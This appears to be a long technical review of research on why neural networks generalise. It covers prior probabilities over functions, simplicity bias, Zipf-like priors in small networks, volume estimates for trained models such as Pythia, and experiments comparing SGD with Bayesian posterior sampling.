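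Both versions assume that learning continues after each label, so neither covers a network that is trained once and then used on a different kind of input. In Poland and Hutter's example with N = 1,024, suppose we stop updating after the first 512 ones. There are 512 hypotheses left, and at each of the next 511 steps one more of them switches to predicting zeros. A sample drawn once and kept has an expected error of 50% on these steps, and so does the majority vote. The average loses 9 bits in total over the 511 steps if it keeps updating, and about 733 bits if it stops. The limit holds under changes in the kind of data, as Bushnaq says, but only if the learner keeps updating.

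### When training samples with the wrong weights

The best argument for similar prior probabilities is that they make the result less sensitive to how training chooses among the fitting functions. Training may follow the posterior only roughly, but some kinds of error do no harm when the probabilities are similar.

Suppose training squares every posterior probability and rescales the results, which exaggerates differences in prior probability. This changes nothing if all fitting functions are equally probable, but if their priors differ, it can largely determine which functions training finds. In the earlier example with one function at 2^−20 and 2^20 functions at 2^−40 each, a true posterior sample is equally likely to be the one function or one of the many. After squaring, the chance of getting one of the many is only about one in a million. If training took square roots instead, that chance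 would be 99.9%.

Having many functions with similar probabilities also protects against random distortions. Suppose the posterior is spread evenly over 1,000 functions, of which 900 generalise well, and training multiplies each function's probability by a random factor between 1/10 and 10, uniform on a logarithmic scale and independent of how well the function generalises. After rescaling, the good functions' share is still about 90%, typically within one or two percentage points, because the errors mostly cancel. If a single good function held the whole 90%, a factor of 1/10 would reduce its share to 47%, even if the other functions kept their original weights.

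Neither advantage helps if training systematically favours functions that generalise badly. If training multiplies the probability of each of the 100 bad functions by 100, the total probability of the good functions drops from 90% to 8%. The drop is the same whether that 90% was spread over 900 functions or belonged to one, because only the totals matter.

Generalisation can also be robust to differences between training and posterior sampling even if the fitting functions' prior probabilities are not similar. If training makes no fitting function more than c times as likely as it is under the posterior, the total probability of functions with high test error can grow at most c-fold, and so can the expected error. For example, if those functions have a total posterior probability of one in ten million and c is 1,000, training will return one of them at most once in ten thousand runs on average.

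The Oxford group's conjecture that modest departures from Bayesian sampling hardly matter is closer to this second argument. It relies on the posterior being strongly biased towards functions with low error and low complexity, as Mingard and colleagues found in their experiments, rather than on functions having similar probabilities. For example, if the good functions together are 10^20 times as probable as the bad ones, a sampler that favours the bad ones by a factor of 10^5 is still 10^15 times as likely to return a good one.

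A harder problem arises if training can't find some functions. In the chat by Lucius and colleagues, Dmitry gave the example of parity, where the label depends on whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an even number of ones. The rule is short, but Dmitry noted that gradient training provably fails to find the most efficient solution. Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to the right parity rule and 10% to functions that do no better than chance on new inputs. A true posterior sample has an expected error of 5%, while training that never finds the rule has an error of 50%. If the 90% were spread over 900 good functions, missing one of them would make little difference, but a training method that misses all functions of that kind would still have an error of 50%.

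## How unequal the prior probabilities of real networks are

We can measure a very small network's prior over functions by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function turns up. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did this for a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. If all the functions were equally probable, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions.

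### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10^10 weight settings from one distribution and 10^7 from each of several others. Some functions turned up over and over again, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the number of draws allowed. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, made little difference. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability close to

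P = 1/(88.7 × r),

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a language.

Under this law, the most probable function has a prior probability of about 1.1%, and the least probable has about 3 × 10^−41, so Valle Pérez and colleagues put the range at 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because the smallest probability that can be estimated by counting 10^10 draws is 10^−10, for a function that turns up once. If the law holds at every rank, the 110 million or so most probable functions should each turn up at least once in 10^10 draws, and together they hold only about a fifth of the prior probability.

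Zipf's law also implies that no single function dominates the prior. Each tenfold range of ranks holds about 2.6% of the total probability. The 2^64 most probable functions together hold half of it, and the rest is spread over a far larger number of functions.

To compare probability with simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure comes from a compression algorithm that builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. A string that needs few entries has low complexity. In a sample of 10^8 random networks, all the functions with high probability had low complexity.

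Counting how often each function appears doesn't work for larger networks, because hardly any function appears twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, the distribution that a random network's outputs follow when its layers are infinitely wide. For ten handwritten digits, these estimates agreed closely with counts from 10^7 random networks of ordinary width. The researchers then had 250 random convolutional networks label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, this time in the sense that fewer images lay close to a change of label.

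The same method gives an estimate of P(S), the prior mass of the fitting functions, for real training data. With 10,000 MNIST images in two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 13.4% on the test error of a convolutional network whose actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 48.5% and the error 32.0%. Their limits come from a formula very similar to Maurer's, so we can work backwards to the prior mass behind them:

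| Training labels | Approximate prior mass |
|---|---|
| MNIST | e^−1,430 |
| CIFAR-10 | e^−6,620 |
| Coin flips (average) | e^−6,931 |

The prior thus favours the real MNIST labels over typical random ones by a factor of about e^5,500, and the real CIFAR-10 labels by about e^300. Both sets of real labels still have a tiny prior probability, and for MNIST it is far below the e^−100 that Maurer inferred from typical test errors. The estimates also depend on the variance of the random weights. When the researchers used the variance they had measured in trained networks, the limits on the error rose above 50%.

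### Why a probable function must be simple

An argument from information theory explains why probability and simplicity go together. Given enough time, a program that contains a description of the architecture and of the distribution of the random weights can compute the probability of every function. It can then assign each function a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. Standard codes give a function with probability P a word of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function with a probability of one in a million gets a word of about 20 bits. The program plus this word is a complete description of the function.

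Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and let c be the length of the program that does the decoding. Then K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, or equivalently

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

This is the coding-theorem bound. It rules out functions that are complex and probable but permits simple, improbable ones. It also doesn't show that a network has any bias. Even a prior that gives every function a probability of 2^−128 satisfies the bound, because any list of 128 bits has a description of about 128 bits. As Valle Pérez and colleagues put it, the argument shows only that if there is a bias, it favours simple functions.

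Simple but improbable functions can't take up much of the prior, however. If K(f) is defined using programs that mark their own end, the sum of 2^−K(f) over all functions is at most 1. The functions whose probability is below 2^−d × 2^−K(f) therefore have a total probability of at most 2^−d, which is about one in a million for d = 20. A random network will almost never compute a function whose probability is far below 2^−K(f), even if many such functions exist.

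The bound is hard to apply exactly because no program can compute K(f) for every function. Researchers instead replace K(f) with a measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity and use the form 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. For small networks, the constant c is also too large. Describing a function of seven yes/no inputs never takes much more than 128 bits, but a program that builds and evaluates a network would be longer than that in any ordinary programming language. The exact bound therefore rules out nothing at this size, and the evidence for the bias comes from the experiment. The bound becomes informative with more inputs, because the number of bits needed to describe a typical function doubles with each extra input while the program barely grows.

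Valle Pérez and colleagues list further conditions. The most uncertain one is that the network should not mostly produce outputs that look random but have a short description, like the digits of π. A compression algorithm would wrongly classify such outputs as complex. No function in the experiments had both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity, which suggests that this condition holds.

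### What counts as simple

The word "simple" needs a definition that doesn't refer to the network. Sterkenburg points out that every probability distribution P defines a measure of description length, log₂(1/P(f)), and by that measure every prior gives simpler functions higher probability. The finding about networks avoids this circularity because it uses a measure that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976, long before anyone compared it with random networks. But it only establishes a bias towards functions that are simple by that measure and similar measures.

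Valle Pérez and colleagues tested how much the choice of complexity measure matters by repeating the comparison with the length of the shortest logical formula for each function and with two measures of how often the output changes when input bits flip. Probability fell with complexity each time, although the measures differed in which regularities they could detect. They also trained networks on targets with exactly as many ones as zeros. The test error still rose with the target's complexity, so the bias is more than a preference for functions that nearly always give the same answer.

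Some critics object to extending results about lists of bits to real data. Images and sounds vary continuously, and a list of outputs doesn't show which inputs are close to each other. Two functions can therefore look equally simple as lists when one changes smoothly and the other jumps between neighbouring inputs. Defenders reply that sampling requires a finite set of functions, and that a trend shared by many measures of simplicity is likely to hold for the right one. This reply is reasonable for the seven-input network, especially since the measures based on flipped bits do take distance into account. It is weaker for images, because measures that give similar results on short bit strings may not do so on functions of photographs.

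Some simple rules are also hard for networks to learn, such as the identity function mentioned earlier. A fully connected network trained to copy odd binary numbers doesn't reliably copy even ones, because the last bit was 1 in every training example and the network has no compact way to represent the rule that each output equals the corresponding input. Recognising palindromes is difficult for a similar reason. Defenders of the simplicity account accept these examples, which are consistent with the coding-theorem bound. They suggest that much of the work on new architectures makes more kinds of pattern easy to represent.

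Sterkenburg is also sceptical about treating the network's prior as a substitute for Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg finds the match with a common compression algorithm interesting, but argues that it can only be a starting point, and that we still need to find out for which kinds of data this particular bias is appropriate.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

In ReLU networks, the bias hardly changes with the variance of the random weights, so the early experiments couldn't show what happens when the bias is weaker. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are small, the network is in the ordered regime, where similar inputs remain similar from layer to layer. When the weights are large, it is in the chaotic regime, where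 small differences grow at each layer until similar inputs have unrelated outputs.

Mingard and colleagues again used networks with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They varied the standard deviation of the weights, σ, from 1 to 8 and drew 10^8 random parameter settings. At σ = 1, the prior was similar to that of a ReLU network. At σ = 8, it was less steep, but the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

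This reduction in steepness had a large effect on generalisation. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted every label, then tested them on the other 64. For each target, 2^64 functions fit the training data, and a learner that picked uniformly among them did no better than chance on any target. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made many more errors than those with σ = 1. The σ = 8 networks usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 networks most often learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

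In a further test with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The error of the uniform learner grew in proportion to the limit, because a higher limit admitted more functions that fitted by accident. For the networks with σ = 1, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity changed the error very little. In 10,000 samples, these networks never produced a fitting function with a complexity much above 70, while those with σ = 8 never produced one much below 70.

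The comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation between probability and simplicity, because the researchers changed the prior but kept the architecture and data the same. However, changing σ also changes where training starts, which could affect the result in other ways. Whether training follows the prior at all is a separate question.

The pattern was similar in larger networks. When Mingard and colleagues raised σ or added layers to tanh networks, error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 increased, and random networks with larger σ produced more complex labellings of MNIST images. But in the ReLU networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues, going beyond two hidden layers shifted the prior towards simpler functions.

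The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that reviewers disagreed about the value of such small models. One called the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic" and said that nobody uses anything like it. Mingard and colleagues compared it to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnets that captures their essential behaviour. They also calculated posteriors for infinitely wide networks and added an experiment with 128 inputs, and got similar results from both. Another reviewer considered the basic puzzle of generalisation fairly well understood for infinitely wide networks, but recommended publication after the researchers explained what their work added. The puzzle does arise in the small network, because 2^64 functions fit the training data when it covers half of the possible inputs, and nearly all of them generalise badly. But experiments on this network can't show which other biases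 matter in a large language model.

### Number against weight

A prior can favour simple functions by a factor of 10^25 and still generalise poorly, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. About 2^k functions have a complexity of k bits, so each extra bit doubles their number. A prior therefore has to at least halve the probability of each function with each extra bit to stop the complex ones from dominating.

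In a simple model, 2^k functions have complexity k, for each k from 1 to 128, and each of them has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−ak), where a measures how steep the prior is. The true function has complexity 20, and we train on n = 40 labels. Any unrelated function fits all 40 by chance with probability 2^−40.

With a = 1, the true function has a weight of 2^−20. At each level of complexity, the number of functions and their individual weights cancel, so the accidental fits at that level have an expected weight of 2^k × 2^−k × 2^−40 = 2^−40. There are 128 = 2^7 levels, so all the accidental fits together have a weight of 2^−33. The true function outweighs them by

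2^−20 / 2^−33 = 2^13,

or about 8,000 to one.

For other values of a, the weight at level k is 2^((1 − a)k) × 2^−40, and we add these up over all the levels. Accidental fits are wrong on about half of new inputs, which gives the expected error of a posterior sample:

| a | True function's weight relative to all accidental fits | Expected error of a sample | Labels needed for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
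| 1.5 | 2^8.7 | 0.1% | 31 |
| 1 | 2^13 | 0.006% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 2^5.3 | 1.2% | 35 |
| 0.8 | 2^−4.5 | 48% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 2^−36 | 50% | 76 |
| 0 | 2^−89 | 50% | 129 |

When a falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a sample goes from nearly always right to hardly better than a coin flip. At a = 0.8, the simplest functions are still about 10^30 times as probable as the most complex ones, but there are so many complex ones that this is not enough. Under the uniform prior (a = 0), even all 128 labels are not quite enough in this rough count. A prior steeper than a = 1 has the opposite problem, because it also reduces the weight of the true function. This would matter more for a more complex target.

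The measured priors are consistent with this model. Under Zipf's law, a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. If we rank functions by complexity, a function of complexity k has a rank of about 2^k, so its probability is proportional to 2^−k, which is the case a = 1. Mingard and colleagues found directly that at σ = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. At σ = 8, the factor of 10^25 between the simplest functions and the average corresponds to an a of roughly 0.65. In the model, it would then take about 60 labels for the true function to match the accidental fits, compared with 27 at a = 1.

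In this model, each level of complexity has a similar total prior probability, but individual fitting functions have very different prior probabilities. With a = 1 and 40 labels, accidental fits are rare at complexities below 40, so a typical accidental fit is at least 2^20 times less probable than the true function.

The model leaves out functions that resemble the target. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits 40 labels with probability 0.99^40, or 67%, so real posteriors contain many functions that closely resemble the target. These generalise well, and they make the posterior less concentrated on one function than it is in the model.

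When there is little data, a simple wrong function can also fit it and be more probable than the true one. With ten labels, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the roughly 500 functions with a complexity of 8 or less fits by accident. At a = 1, such a function would be at least 2^12 times as probable as the true one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a similar effect in weight space. The solutions that networks find with a small dataset have the largest volume among those that fit it, and adding data changes which solutions have large volumes. A solution that generalises better can therefore have a smaller volume, and training may be unlikely to find it without more data.

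### Trained networks with millions of weights

Counting random networks is infeasible for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from the trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding weight space behaves almost identically. They find how far the weights can move in a random direction before the network's predictions change by a set amount, then combine the distances from many directions into a volume. They weight each part of this volume by its probability density under the distribution of the initial weights.

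The method was applied to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. The neighbourhood was the set of networks around the trained one whose predictions differed from its predictions by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence (relative entropy). The estimated chance of drawing a network from this neighbourhood at random was 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

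The true probability of getting a network that behaves like Pythia is probably higher, because the estimate covers only one neighbourhood, and weight settings outside it can compute the same function, for example after swapping hidden units. The method also tends to underestimate the neighbourhood's volume. In N dimensions, volume depends on the Nth power of distance, so a few unusually long directions contribute almost all of it, and a random search tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimates by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they had no exact values to compare them with.

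The estimate corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, while a standard single-precision number takes up only 32 bits. Listing all the weights would therefore describe the network in fewer bits than its estimated probability implies, so we can't use the estimate to measure how complex Pythia's function is. The estimate is still consistent with the coding-theorem bound, which allows a function to be less probable than its complexity suggests.

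Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and rewarded one of them, the "poisoned" one, for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume at the end of training. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of the training, but fell below it after about 30,000 steps, around when its performance on new images clearly worsened.

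This is limited support for the volume hypothesis, since it comes from one pair of networks and a method of unknown accuracy. It also compares only single neighbourhoods. Badly generalising functions could each have a smaller volume but a larger total volume because there are more of them, as in the model above when a is below 1.

### Telling functions apart

Whether two functions have similar prior probabilities depends on what we count as one function. In experiments with images, what counts as one function depends on the number of test images, since two networks that agree on the first 100 may differ on the 101st.

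Suppose that a posterior sample differs from the most common answer on 1% of images, independently for each image. With 100 test images, the labelling that gives the most common answer on every image has a posterior probability of 0.99^100, or 37%. A labelling that differs on one particular image has a probability of only 0.37%, so one function appears to dominate the others.

If we use 10,000 test images instead, the likeliest labelling has a probability of 2 × 10^−44. A typical sample differs from it on about 100 images, and each difference makes a labelling 99 times less probable. The number of differences varies by about ten from sample to sample, so two typical samples can easily differ in probability by a factor of 10^20. But the logarithms of their probabilities are within about 10% of each other, because both probabilities are around 10^−243. We could therefore describe these functions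 as extremely unequal or as fairly similar, depending on whether we compare their probabilities or the logarithms.

The networks are the same in both cases. A sample still differs from the most common answer on 1% of images, and two samples still disagree on about 2%. These rates determine how much worse a single sample can do than the average. Unlike ratios of prior probabilities, they don't depend on how many images we use to define a function.

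The same problem affects volumes in weight space. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power N/2, where N is the number of weights. Allowing a change of 0.1 nats instead of 0.01 would therefore make the neighbourhood more probable by a factor of about 10^(15.5 million). Its probability would still be around 1 in 10^(3.4 × 10^8). No single cutoff is correct, so comparing two networks is only meaningful if the same cutoff is used for both.

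### From good generalisation back to the prior

If training does return something close to a posterior sample, its success implies that labellings with few test errors have a far higher prior probability, on average, than the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 test images with yes/no labels, and at least half of all posterior samples have a test error of 1% or less. Of the 2^10,000 ways to label the images, fewer than 2^808 have so few errors. Together these labellings have at least half of the posterior probability, and all the others share the remainder. The average prior probability of a labelling with so few errors must then be at least 2^9,192 (about 10^2,767) times that of the others.

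Good generalisation is therefore strong evidence that the functions that fit the training data don't all have similar prior probabilities. The argument doesn't depend on any measure of simplicity. It also applies to networks that can't compute some functions at all, since those functions have a prior probability of zero.

Test errors alone don't show how the good functions divide their share of the probability. One function might hold nearly all of it, or 2^800 functions might hold equal parts. Measuring how often independently sampled networks disagree would help, but the example with 100 and 10,000 images shows that the same rate of disagreement can occur with one dominant labelling or with none, depending on how finely we divide the functions.

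Good generalisation is also weak evidence of exactly how steep the prior is. In the model with a true function of complexity 20, setting a to 0.5 gives chance performance with 40 labels, but with 80 labels the true function outweighs the accidental fits by about 19 to one, and the expected error of a sample is around 2.5%. Someone who saw only the result with 80 labels couldn't tell whether a was 0.5 or 1. They would need to know how the error changes with the amount of data, or measure the prior directly.

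Poor generalisation alone doesn't show that a prior is flat, because a steep prior that favours the wrong functions also leads to poor generalisation. Valle Pérez and colleagues, however, reason that enough bias implies good generalisation, so poor generalisation implies little bias. They illustrate this with older methods that assume only that nearby inputs have similar labels. If such a method divides each of ten input dimensions into two halves, it has 2^10 = 1,024 regions to label independently, and all 2^1,024 ways of labelling them are about equally probable. With this nearly flat prior, the method needs data from almost every region.

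An inference from test error is always about how well a prior matches a particular kind of data. Networks succeed on so many scientific problems that Mingard and colleagues suggest the networks' bias must reflect something about the structure of the natural world. If so, a network's success is evidence about the data as well as the prior.

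## Does gradient training sample in proportion to prior mass?

The results about posterior samples apply to trained networks only if training finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as posterior sampling. Mingard and colleagues tested this directly in a 2021 paper.

### A million training runs

Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, which learned to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2^100 (about 10^30) functions fit the training data. The test had four steps:

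1. Draw random initial weights, train with SGD until the network labels every training image correctly, and record its labels on the 100 test images.
2. Repeat this a million times. The share of runs that end at a function estimates the probability that SGD finds it.
3. Draw a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which describes the same network with infinitely wide layers, and count the functions in the same way.
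4. Compare the two frequencies for each function.

On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images, and the posterior samples mislabelled 1.61%. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. For these common functions, the two methods' probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average fitting function has a posterior probability of 10^−30.

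The researchers used squared error for this comparison because it gives the Gaussian process an exact posterior. The more common logarithmic loss required a further approximation, and the match was somewhat less close. They found similar agreement for several other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

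The optimiser's settings also affected the test error. With Adam and logarithmic loss, raising the batch size (the number of images used for each step) from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They attribute the fact that networks generalise at all to the prior, and further improvements in a good network to the optimiser's settings. This division is reasonable, but the second-order effects are large compared with the gap between a posterior sample and the average. The change in batch size multiplied the error by 2.4, while a posterior sample's error is at most twice the average's when the target comes from the prior.

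### How much the match shows

The agreement between SGD and the posterior tests far fewer independent quantities than the 10^30 possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly a product of 100 numbers, one for each image. If SGD mislabels each image about as often as posterior sampling does, the two will also agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that both methods mislabel the same images at similar rates.

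The comparison also covers only the most probable functions. Functions with many errors are too rare to turn up in a million runs, so the researchers could only conjecture that SGD follows the posterior for these too. Larger test sets are impractical because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so the comparison doesn't apply to practical ones. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit, and Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that the approximation agreed well with random networks of ordinary width on ten images. The approximation is therefore plausible for the networks in the experiment. The objection is stronger if the result is extended to narrower networks,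 or to networks whose training departs further from the infinite-width description.

### Why training might resemble sampling

In a linear model, gradient descent can produce exact posterior samples. Suppose a model has two weights, its prediction on the only training input is their sum, and the right answer is 2. We draw both initial weights independently from a standard normal distribution. Gradient descent changes the two weights by equal amounts, so their difference stays the same while their sum moves to 2. For example, weights that start at (1, −1) end at (2, 0).

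The posterior also contains only weights that add up to 2. For independent normal weights with equal variance, the difference is independent of the sum, so learning the sum doesn't change the distribution of the difference. Training therefore gives the same distribution as conditioning the initial weights on the data. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof of this for linear regression with Gaussian initial weights.

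Very wide networks trained in very small steps behave almost like linear models. Mingard and colleagues included the theory of this limit, the neural tangent kernel, in their comparison. The kernel's average error was 1.69%, close to that of the other methods, but the functions it found covered only 77.5% of the posterior probability and 65.8% of the SGD runs. The limit makes a rough match between training and sampling unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the details.

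The argument is less precise for ordinary networks. A function's basin of attraction is the set of initial weights from which training reaches it. Functions that occupy vastly more of weight space than others probably have larger basins too, though the two sizes may not be exactly proportional. Mingard and colleagues compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often are also the ones evolution tends to reach first.

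By this argument, the match should be poorer when the posterior is less concentrated, and an experiment with 20% of the training labels randomised confirmed this. The test error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. Training found the functions that made up 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at a function that appeared among those samples.

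### Random networks that fit a few images

Guess and Check draws exact posterior samples from networks of any width without relying on a Gaussian process, but it is only practical with very few training examples. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used it to argue for the volume hypothesis. They gave LeNet, a small convolutional network, between 2 and 32 images from two classes, and redrew all its weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until it fitted the images. The network had over 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while mislabelling 10,000 test images. The random fits nevertheless generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

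This comparison was between networks with similar training losses. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights by a large number can lower the loss without changing any label, so Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights before grouping the networks by loss. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do "much much better" without the grouping, because most random fits have higher losses. But a posterior sample can be any fitting network, whatever its loss, so to find out whether training does better than a posterior sample, we need to compare all the fits from each method.

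Peleg and Hein compared SGD with random fits, using 2,000 networks per method, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, and the random fits reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD improved to 96.3%, while the random fits hardly changed.

The initialisation matters for SGD because large initial weights produce large outputs. Once such a network labels every training image correctly, its loss is tiny and the gradients almost vanish, so training nearly stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. The random fits are unaffected because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its labels. The earlier agreement was largely the result of training the SGD networks badly.

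If the target came from the prior, averaging over the posterior could not explain a difference this large. No method could then have an expected error below half that of a posterior sample. The posterior sample's error here was 17.2%, so the limit would be 8.6%, and SGD's error was 3.7%. The limit applies to an average over many targets, so a result from one pair of digits isn't conclusive, but it suggests that SGD has a useful bias that the prior lacks. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that already fitted the data, further training improved test accuracy in almost every case.

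Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Widening the layers made SGD's solutions more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of random fits or the probability of finding one. SGD also found larger margins in wider networks, meaning that the training images were further from the decision boundary. Adding layers made random fits less accurate, while the accuracy of SGD's solutions fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

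All these experiments used at most 32 training images, too few for the guarantees based on P(S) to be very useful. With 16 examples and 95% confidence, the error limit would be 17% even if every random network fitted the data. So the theory isn't contradicted when a posterior sample performs poorly on such a small training set. We need larger training sets to see whether posterior samples catch up with trained networks, but Guess and Check is far too slow for them.

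### Measuring the volume of good and bad fits

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes that are too small to find by random sampling. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy took up the most volume, and the typical accuracy increased with depth.

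Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to larger networks, with up to a million weights in the first version. They measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test performance. According to the 2026 journal version, the networks that take up the most volume at low training loss generally did better on test data than those found by SGD. This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found. The advantage was smaller in wider networks and disappeared in one task when the network was wide enough.

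Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict, since Yang and colleagues had used much more. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each of which could only be −1 or 1. A network with N such weights has exactly 2^N settings, so volume is a count of settings.

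Counting them one by one is impossible, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm. It estimates the number of settings, g, for each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination.
2. Flip a few weights at random. If the new combination has a lower estimate than the current one, accept the change. If its estimate is higher, accept with probability g(current)/g(new), so a combination that seems 1,000 times as common is accepted one time in 1,000.
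3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now is by a factor, initially about 2.7. This discourages the walk from staying there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is almost exactly 1.

The method visits rare combinations as often as common ones, so it can compare volumes that differ by enormous factors. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The walks covered only training accuracies within five errors of perfect and a limited range of test accuracies around the most common one. Even so, the longest run took over 600 hours.

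For each training set, they compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with that of gradient training. These are the results for the smallest network, where gradient descent uses all the training images at every step and SGD uses small batches:

| Training set | Random fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
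| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST, gradient descent's lead over a random fit fell from 30 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. There were exceptions, such as a deeper network on MNIST, for which the lead grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

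The trend is less clear in the ratio of error rates. With 30 MNIST images, a random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, but with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The absolute gap has to shrink eventually if both methods approach perfect accuracy, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that training is becoming more like sampling.

Pakman and colleagues' results make it plausible that the amount of data explains much of the disagreement. But random fits never overtook gradient training in their experiments, as they did in Yang and colleagues'. Random fits were also better in wider networks, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the particular networks and datasets. They also caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones. Gradient training needs a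 special procedure for such weights, which may affect the comparison.

### What a narrow peak implies

The number of fitting networks fell very quickly on both sides of the most common test accuracy, and the peak became sharper with more data. Almost every posterior sample therefore has nearly the same accuracy. With 600 MNIST images, a random fit of the smallest network is almost certain to have an accuracy close to 75%. Networks that reach gradient descent's 88.5% exist, but they are so rare among the fitting networks that random sampling would almost never find one.

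The expected error of a sample is an average over draws, so it could come from a mixture of excellent and terrible networks. When the distribution of errors has a narrow peak, a single network is hardly ever much worse than expected.

The narrow peak in the distribution of accuracies doesn't show whether the posterior average would do better than a single sample. That depends on whether different samples make the same mistakes, and the peak can be equally narrow whether or not they do.

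A narrow peak can also arise when the fitting functions' prior probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. This can happen because the test set is large and errors on different images are nearly independent, as Mingard and colleagues observed in their networks. If a sample gets each of 10,000 images right independently with probability 75%, its accuracy varies by only about 0.4 percentage points from draw to draw.

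### Width, depth and the volume hypothesis

Theorems show that random fits can generalise very well or not at all, depending on the architecture and the amount of data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a much simpler problem than image classification. The aim is to recover a hidden matrix from incomplete information, as when a film service predicts missing ratings from known ones. This is possible if the matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The model represents the matrix as a product of other matrices, whose entries are the weights.

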